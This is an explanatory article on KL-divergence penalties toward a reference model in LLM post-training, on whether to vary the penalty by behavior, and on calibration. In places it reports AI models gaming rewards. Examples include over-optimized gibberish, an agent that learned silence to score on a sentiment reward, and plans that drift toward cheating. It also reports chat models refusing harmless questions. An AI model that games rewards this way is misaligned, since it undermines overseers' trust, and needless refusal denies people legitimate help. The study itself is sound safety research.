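# Which behaviors of a language model should stay close to its pretrained version, and which should be free to change

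## The reference model, the penalty for leaving it, and the proposal to vary that penalty

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training*, which is all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a consistent manner. Post-training can also damage what the model learned in pretraining. Many developers therefore keep a frozen copy of an earlier version, the *reference model*, and penalize the model during training for moving away from it. A single number, β, sets the strength of this penalty. That strength is usually the same for everything the model does, whether it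 recalls a date, expresses doubt or refuses to help with a burglary. It is an open question whether one strength suits all of these behaviors.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that really came next in a stretch of text more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and the way web pages are written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, also named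 Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. It uses the same training rule as pretraining, but the model now learns to predict example answers to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote such answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Roughly 13,000 prompts with answers were enough to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

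In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model trains on answers it generates itself instead of on fixed ones. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The assistant then answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer as a whole, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO made the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences. When OpenAI trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of the contractors and tested them on rankings from the rest, the models gave the preferred answer the higher score 69.6% of the time.

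In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It checks the answer to a mathematics problem against the key, or runs the model's code against tests. The name comes from the 2024 Tülu 3 project, and DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1. Such a program is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but if it only marks answers right or wrong, it gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a well-justified answer.

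### The penalized objective

Both kinds of reinforcement learning can carry the penalty. With π for the model in training, ρ for the reference model, x for a prompt, y for an answer and r for the reward, training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where E is the average over prompts and over answers that π itself produces. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of *drift*, or how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

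KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Suppose a harmful request has only two possible answers, helping and refusing. The reference model helps with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, and after training the model does each half of the time. The log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, for helping and ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, for refusing. Weighted by the trained model's probabilities, these average 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Real requests have too many possible answers to sum over, so trainers sample answers from π and use the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models. PPO usually subtracts this difference from the reward token by token, while GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, includes it directly in the loss, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

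The divergence is not symmetric. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives 0.37 nats for the same example. The version in the penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), is called *reverse* KL, and it penalizes the model for giving answers that the reference model would rarely give. *Forward* KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), penalizes it for abandoning answers that the reference model considered likely. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two dates, and the trained model puts 99% on one of them. Reverse KL is 0.64 nats and cannot exceed 0.69, even if the second date's probability falls to zero. Forward KL is 1.61 nats and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The standard penalty therefore does little to prevent this sort of overconfidence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better when training a small model on mathematics, probably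 because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than mathematics requires. Someone who wanted to preserve the model's uncertainty might count that variety in favor of forward KL.

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If refusing has a reward of 1 and helping has a reward of 0 in the example above, refusals rise from 10% to only 23% when β is 1, but to 99.96% when β is 0.1. When β is zero, nothing in the objective favors the reference model, and any policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers is optimal.

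### Why developers added the penalty

The idea was applied to music before it was applied to chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. Such rules leave out most of what makes a tune pleasant. They therefore penalized the network for diverging from a frozen copy of its pretrained version, so that the rewards would not overwrite what it had learned from real music.

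Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. One of their tasks was to continue a passage of fiction cheerfully. The labelers judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, the model trained without the penalty produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". The penalty also kept the model's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. When the output moves far from that kind of text, the reward model's scores become unreliable, and training can raise them while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimization*. Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning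 that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

The penalty alone was not enough to preserve a model's abilities, which had mattered to Jaques and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a KL penalty toward its SFT model, but it still did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning and weighting it with a separate coefficient.

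The early work did not always fix β in advance. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. They instead chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. At each step the controller took the relative gap between the two, capped it at 20% either way, and changed β by a tenth of that, so by at most 2%. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones, over 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference. The allowed distance therefore already differed by task, but only between separate runs. Practice later went back to a small fixed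 β, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, and several recent recipes drop the penalty.

### The proposal

The alternative is to vary the penalty β by behavior, setting it low for refusal and honesty norms and high for factual knowledge and calibration. The question about the president in 2006 helps define the terms.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A base model's confidence in an answer, such as "George W. Bush", is the probability it gives to that answer as the continuation. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. An assistant's token probabilities can be read the same way, but it can also state its confidence in words, which may not match those probabilities. Post-training often makes calibration worse.

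*Honesty norms* require a model not to assert what it disbelieves, to admit ignorance, and not to give way to a user's false claim. If the user replies that the president in 2006 was Al Gore, an assistant with these norms politely maintains that it was Bush. A base model has no such rule. It continues the transcript in whatever way the preceding text makes likely, which may mean giving in, as plenty of people in its training text do. Honesty is also hard to measure, since one would have to compare the output with what the model "believes". Ouyang and colleagues instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements were true.

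*Refusal* is declining to do what the user asks. If a user asks how to break into the president's email, a base model might well continue as a hacking forum would, but an assistant should refuse. Models can also refuse requests they should answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that refused harmless questions because of single words such as "kill".

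A small calculation shows why one might use two penalty strengths. In the earlier example of a harmful request, the reference model refuses 10% of the time, and refusing gets a reward of 1. Suppose there is also a factual question for which the reference model gives one date 70% of the time, and that 70% is the right degree of confidence. The reward model favors firm answers, giving 1 for the likelier date and 0 for the other. With β at 0.1, the model almost always refuses the harmful request, as intended, but it also becomes practically certain of the date. With β at 5, its confidence in the date stays close to the reference, at 74%, but it refuses the request only 12% of the time. No single β produces both reliable refusals and the right confidence, but using 0.1 for the request and 5 for the date does. The example assumes a bad reward for the factual question. If the reward scored confidence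 properly, the penalty would hardly be needed there, which is the reasoning of people who would rather train a behavior toward an outside standard than keep it close to an old model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, comes close to the proposal when it states that "different domains benefit from varying strengths of KL regularization". But a domain is a kind of task, and a single task can involve several of these behaviors at once.

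### Close to which model?

The proposal refers to the pretrained version, but the reference model is often a different model. Ziegler and colleagues used a model without any assistant training. OpenAI used the SFT model for InstructGPT, and that became the common choice. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reference as typically a snapshot from after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. The reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Papers also use "base model" to mean different things. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), the reference is "often but not necessarily" the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses "the initial base model" as its reference in every experiment, but one of its two starting models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,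 which Meta had already trained as an assistant.

The choice of reference model can reverse the advice. A tight penalty toward a base model keeps refusals about as rare as they are in web text. If the reference is an aligned checkpoint, the same penalty preserves newly trained refusals and honesty norms, along with any damage that training did to calibration. In *Selective Generalization*, Clarke, Cocola and colleagues wanted to teach a model new capabilities from data that might corrupt its conduct, so they applied a KL penalty only on examples of aligned behavior to preserve that conduct. The proposal does the reverse, but the two approaches are compatible because their reference models differ. A developer could hold facts to the base model and refusals to a later checkpoint, but this would require running two frozen models over every sampled answer, and running one is already expensive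 at scale.

### Two premises

When the base model is the reference, the proposal depends on the base model being a good standard for the behaviors kept close to it and a poor one for those left free to change. It is clearly a poor standard for refusal, since it has no policy on refusing. Whether it is a good standard for factual knowledge depends on where that knowledge comes from. Lambert defends an "elicitation" view, on which the base model already contains most of the eventual ability and post-training draws it out. He rejects the stronger "superficial alignment hypothesis", on which post-training teaches little beyond format and style. Base models trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning start to write long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Where post-training adds ability in this way, a strong penalty for leaving the base model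 hinders that learning.

The base model is often wrong even on plain facts. If it gives the right date 30% of the time, and the reward always favors the right date, then with β at 5 the trained model gives the right date only 34% of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that when the reference is imperfect, a penalty on the model's whole distribution, in either direction, keeps even the optimal policy from being as correct as it could otherwise be. A model can still be perfectly calibrated when it usually gets the facts wrong, as long as it assigns 30% probability to answers that are right 30% of the time. The base model may therefore be a good standard for calibration but a mediocre one for facts, although the proposal puts both under the same tight penalty.

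The other premise is that training can change one behavior without changing another. A bug during the GPT-2 work suggests that this is possible for some pairs of behaviors. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text the lowest ratings, so overnight the model learned to write such text whatever the prompt. Its writing stayed fluent throughout, even though a single β applied to all its behavior.

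Facts, doubts and norms are harder to separate than that. All prompts share one set of weights, so an update that teaches refusal on dangerous questions can change the answers to innocent ones, as happened with the models that refused innocent questions containing "kill". A developer can set β for a prompt or a token, but not directly for a behavior. Two sentences about a drug may contain a dose, a "probably" and a refusal to go further. And when a model writes "I'm not sure", it admits the doubt because of an honesty norm, while whether the doubt is warranted depends on calibration, so a loose penalty on those words lets both the norm and the calibration change.

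## What theory says about how tightly to hold each behavior

The exact solution of the penalized objective makes it possible to calculate how far each behavior will move at a given β. It follows from a short derivation. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over the possible answers:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The probabilities π(y) must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

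r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The trained model's odds between two answers are therefore the reference model's odds times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward. An answer that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible, whatever its reward. Language models give at least a sliver of probability to every string, but an answer that starts at one in a billion needs a reward lead of about 21β over its rivals just to reach even odds.

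### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the optimal policy. In one of their examples, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so with β at 1 the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on producing inoffensive text. They prove that maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the trained model to this posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent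 does and observes during a task.

On this reading, β determines how strongly a unit of reward counts as evidence. If one response earns 1 more unit of reward than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 22,026 when β is 0.1. A developer who varies β by behavior is deciding how far the reward should outweigh the prior for each one. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from training a network to approximate it, since either step can fail on its own.

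Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define the target. For a strict rule, such as never cursing, the target can be the reference model with every text that contains a curse removed and the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A developer could treat refusals of clearly harmful requests in the same way. A very small β would also produce near-certain refusal, but it would push the model toward whichever wording of the refusal scores highest.

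### A refusal and a date

In the earlier example of a harmful request and a date, the reward favored the likelier date as strongly as it favored refusing. A much weaker bias also causes trouble. Suppose that refusing, which the reference model now does 5% of the time, still earns 1 more than helping, but that raters' slight taste for confidence earns the likelier date, again at a well-calibrated 70%, only 0.2 more than the alternative. The formula gives these results:

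| β | Probability of refusing | Drift on the request | Confidence in the date | Drift on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 nats | 74% | 0.004 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.0 nats | 94.5% | 0.19 nats |

No intermediate value of β works for both cases. The log-odds shift by the reward lead divided by β, so the shift for the date is one fifth of the shift for the refusal at any β. Getting the model to refuse 99% of the time requires a β of about 0.13, but that raises its confidence in the date to 91%. Limiting that confidence to 75% requires a β of about 0.8, but then the model refuses only 16% of the time.

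The amount of drift is a poor measure of the damage. At β = 0.1, the harmful request accounts for 94% of the combined drift, and all of that change is desirable. The remaining 0.19 nats are enough to make the model assign only 5.5% probability to an alternative that is right 30% of the time. A developer who tracked only the average drift would hardly notice this error.

Rewarding correct answers instead of confident ones would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the model faces many questions on which its favored answer is right 70% of the time, it cannot tell which ones it has wrong, and a program gives a reward of 1 for each right answer. The favored answer earns 0.7 on average and the alternative 0.3. At β = 0.1, this 0.4 difference raises the model's confidence to 99.2%, which is worse overconfidence than the raters' mild preference for confidence produced. Korbak and colleagues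 note that without a penalty, even a reward that captures human preferences perfectly destroys the model's uncertainty.

### The case for a single β

There is still a good argument for using one β everywhere. A developer who wants the most reward from a fixed total amount of drift across all prompts should move drift from prompts where another nat adds little reward to prompts where it adds more, until another nat adds the same reward on every prompt. A single β produces exactly this allocation.

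To see why, write t for 1/β and let it rise slowly from zero. On any prompt, the expected reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, and the KL divergence grows at t times that variance. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1/t, which is β. At β = 0.1, a small increase in KL divergence would therefore raise the expected reward by 0.1 units per nat on both the harmful request and the question about the date. Tightening the penalty on one and loosening it on the other, with the total KL divergence unchanged, would lower the total expected reward.

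The same derivatives show that the earliest drift adds the most reward per nat. While the drift is small, the gain in reward is proportional to its square root. Even under a tight penalty, the model can therefore move somewhat wherever answers differ in reward. In the example above, a drift of 0.004 nats was enough to raise confidence by four points. Korbak and colleagues mention an experiment in which reward grew roughly as the square root of the drift throughout RLHF, which their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

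The argument for a single β assumes that the measured reward is worth maximizing and that a nat of drift does the same harm on every prompt. Unequal penalties make sense where either assumption fails. This is an inference from the formula, not a published theorem, and it assumes the model can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others.

The formula also depends on r and β only through their ratio, r/β. Doubling β on a prompt leads to the same optimum as halving the rewards there, so a developer who wants to vary the penalty can rescale the rewards instead. But compared with doubling β, halving the rewards also halves that prompt's influence on the shared weights during training.

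### Reasons to make it unequal

Rewards differ in reliability. A program that checks a proof is rarely wrong, whereas raters who like a confident tone will also reward it in wrong answers. The closest theoretical result on how the penalty for leaving the reference policy should depend on reliability is in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). The paper studies proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions typical of the reference policy. Optimizing such a proxy can still leave the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy, which the paper defines as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* proves that the penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that it can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. The theorem uses a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence between the situations and actions that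 two policies lead to. It also covers only one policy with one proxy, so applying it separately to each behavior is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. A 70-billion-parameter reward model still worked with a small β and gave better results there. The best β also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares answers, were highest at the lowest β tried, probably because the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences. Scores on a mathematics test fell significantly at the same setting.

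Another response to unreliable rewards is to correct them and keep β unchanged. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces each reward with a distribution of mean μ and variance σ². A hypothetical adversary can shift this distribution toward lower rewards, subject to a KL penalty. If the distribution is normal, the corrected reward is μ − σ²/(2β). A single β can then work for both refusing the harmful request and giving the favored date. Suppose σ is 0.2 for both and zero for the alternatives. At β = 0.1, the correction subtracts 0.2 from each of the two rewards. This cancels the raters' preference for the date, so confidence stays at 70%. The reward for refusing is still 0.8 higher than for the alternative, so the probability of refusing reaches 99.4%.

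The correction requires σ, which ordinary reward models don't provide because they output a single number. A developer can train several and measure how much they disagree, but with five models the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. The models can also share a mistake. If nearly all raters like confident answers, the reward models will agree with one another, and σ will be small where it should be large. The sign of the correction depends on its purpose. A plain Bayesian average over the uncertainty gives μ + σ²/(2β), which favors an uncertain answer because it might be excellent. Hahami and colleagues recommend a minus sign when the aim is to prevent reward hacking. The ordinary KL penalty already provides some of this caution. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that the penalty makes a policy robust to a range of errors in the reward, and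 that a stronger penalty protects against larger errors, which is a reason to raise β where the reward is less trustworthy.

The quality of the reference model also differs by behavior. A base model is a poor standard for refusal, but pretraining tends to produce accurate probabilities for facts, such as the 70% it gives the date. Raters' preference for confident answers isn't evidence about when something happened, so a careful Bayesian would leave the odds unchanged, but at β = 0.1 the formula multiplies them by 7.4. The same reasoning supports a loose penalty when the reference model's probabilities are badly wrong and the reward comes from a reliable answer key.

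Finally, a nat of drift can do very different amounts of harm, because KL divergence depends only on probabilities and not on meaning. If the reference model opens an answer with "Certainly" once in 200 times, and training makes it do so every time, the drift is 5.3 nats, but the user loses only variety. That is nearly 28 times the drift that ruined the model's confidence in the date. A developer who knew the harm per nat for each behavior would naturally make β proportional to it. Estimating that harm takes experiments, partly because a change on one prompt spreads to others through the shared weights.

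### Where no β is enough

The formula describes training that has converged, and real training often stops earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often add little compared with stopping training once drift reaches a chosen threshold. The penalty yields more measured reward for the same drift, but no more true reward. But stopping early ends training for every behavior at once, so the model's refusals cannot keep changing while the dates it gives stay the same.

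A more serious problem arises if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

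Suppose, for example, that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Raising the chance of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference model. Raising the chance of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum at any β. If the extreme rewards come from errors and true utility is light-tailed, these policies are barely more useful than the reference model, because such a small divergence cannot raise a light-tailed quantity by much.

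Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls toward zero. They consider the independence assumption unrealistic, and it is hard to weaken without losing the result. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of utility, but it varies widely for mediocre answers and is absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then yields mediocre answers, because only they can score that high.

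Current reward models probably do not produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with a small reward model and with Starling 7B-alpha, and scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling scored too highly. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A reward with an upper bound, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But some real goals have no natural bound, and a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

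*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong forum post that gives a version of the argument, originally described a policy changed by large rewards as impossible to tell from the reference model by its actions. A reader objected in the comments that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out during training. The author changed "impossible" to "difficult" but remained worried about future training methods whose rewards people could not inspect so easily.

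The reference model can fail too, even when drift is measured accurately. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that imitates people the developer trusts. Suppose a careful employee never deletes a client's files, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule deletion out. The employee's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the employee is infinite because it will sometimes delete files and the employee never does.

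Their main theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and favors those with short programs. It also assumes that the agent's reward is flawed, so that nearly maximal reward is dangerous. For any program that predicts the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and reward-seeking behavior afterward. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event happens. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking version about a millionth of the weight of the original. An agent that adopts this version adds roughly 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it acts afterward. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

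Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base model Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A constant penalty was hard to tune because either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

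With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment classifier scored the silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum score. Most of the drift came in the first few turns, after which the reference model also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same budget, although the drift per token was smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

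The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can redirect an imitative model, with little KL divergence from that model, toward a simple policy that the people it imitates would hardly ever follow. It does not test the assumption that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators gives it, and the agent asks a person for help when these probabilities add up to too little. With high probability, an agent close to this reference is at least as close to the demonstrators. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model for language at a practical scale.

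### Sentences and plans

Some writers on AI safety forums are more hopeful about the penalty. They start from a thought experiment in which someone asks a powerful machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing up the building. An agent that stays close to a model of human text, they argue, would be much more likely to carry her out the door, because people rarely suggest using explosives to rescue someone. They compare the penalty to *quantilization*, which *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes as choosing at random among the top-scoring options instead of always taking the best one.

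The comparison is only approximate. An agent that samples from the top 1% of a reference model's actions cannot make any action more than 100 times as likely as it was. A KL penalty limits only the average log-ratio between new and old probabilities, so a single action can exceed that limit. In the heavy-tailed example above, some answers became 10,000 times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* therefore suggests capping how much the odds of any action can change.

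Skeptics reply that the penalty constrains wording much more than plans. It prevents gibberish, but a model can still write pages of natural prose that lead up to cheating on its task. The divergence over a whole trajectory does include the choice of plan, but that choice adds little. Always adopting a plan that the reference model would follow once in a million times adds 13.8 nats, less than the 20 nats that a drift of 0.02 nats per token in ordinary phrasing adds over a thousand tokens. Once the text has made the plan seem reasonable, the reference model may well continue it too, in which case the remaining steps add almost nothing.

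The remaining protection depends heavily on β. If the reward for the one-in-a-million plan is 1 higher than for its alternatives, the plan's probability rises to 2% when β is 0.1 and to 99.8% when β is 0.05. A developer who weakens the penalty to teach refusal or honesty may therefore also make strange strategies more likely on the same prompts, if the reward happens to favor them.

One possible response is to penalize changes in the situations an agent reaches instead of changes in its actions. The discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* cites an example from Laidlaw and colleagues in which a small change in actions, a slightly higher probability of one sharp turn on a cliff road, is enough to take a car somewhere a safe driver never goes. In tests that included traffic control, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, they found that penalizing changes in the situations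 reached gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in actions.

Repeated training can also gradually remove the protection. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and the rewards stay the same, the exponents add up. Ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1, with refusal at 99.9% and confidence in the date at 94.5%, even though each round looks cautious on its own. Developers may also drop the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 use no reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so Lambert and his coauthors set β to zero.

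## Calibration before and after post-training

The formula for the optimal policy implies that even a slight reward for sounding sure makes a well-calibrated model overconfident. Released models mostly fit that prediction. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made the model's calibration worse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They also checked the public reports on nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Newer evidence therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, who test models whose developers publish both a base and a post-trained version.

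The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

Researchers measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, by the confidence it states, or by *sampled confidence*, the share of answers that agree when the model answers the same question many times. A model can be well calibrated on one measure and poorly calibrated on another, and the case for keeping it close to its base version depends on which measure matters.

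### Why base models tend to be well calibrated

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any single wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the city. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured sampled confidence. They put five example questions with answers in the prompt, drew 50 answers to each new question, and grouped the answers that meant the same, using a second language model where simple text matching was not enough. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 is the model's confidence. If 35 answers name Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

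Their explanation of why this confidence should be accurate starts from the loss that pretraining minimizes, the average negative log-probability of the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of two-choice questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. If the network can easily learn that change, the optimizer should have made it by the end of pretraining.

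Suppose we multiply the probability of every wording of a model's favored answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescale. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. In the penalized objective, a reward changes the reference model in the same way, with exp(r/β) as the factor. A reward that favors whichever answer is already more likely therefore brings back the kind of calibration error that pretraining removes.

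The rest of the argument is less secure. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first word, which requires information about the answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that if the network has that information, a small added circuit can make the adjustment. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining learns every adjustment that is easy to learn.

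To test the idea, they trained a small set of extra weights on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give, right or wrong. Where this was easy to learn, the model was well calibrated. Learning to predict the answers was hardest for models that reasoned step by step before answering, and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

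The main experiment covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 evaluations. The questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a phrase or a sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a visible difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. This supports treating calibration separately from factual knowledge.

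The result is a limited reason to preserve a base model's probabilities. It concerns only the top answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the probabilities of all the alternatives to be right. It also depends on the questions resembling the pretraining text, so the researchers would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### What post-training changes

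Many of the post-trained models in the same experiment were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models more closely: Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was much worse. SFT keeps the pretraining loss, which favors accurate probabilities, whereas DPO drops it. DPO's loss derives from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF, so the model lost calibration even though its training penalized departures from the better-calibrated SFT model.

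But SFT can also worsen calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models and tested them on multiple-choice questions in dozens of languages. On a 42-language test, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.051 to 0.317 after training on one dataset and to 0.185 after training on another. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.023 to about 0.07. Mistral-7B's calibration got slightly worse on that test, but on a harder one with up to ten options, its ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13.

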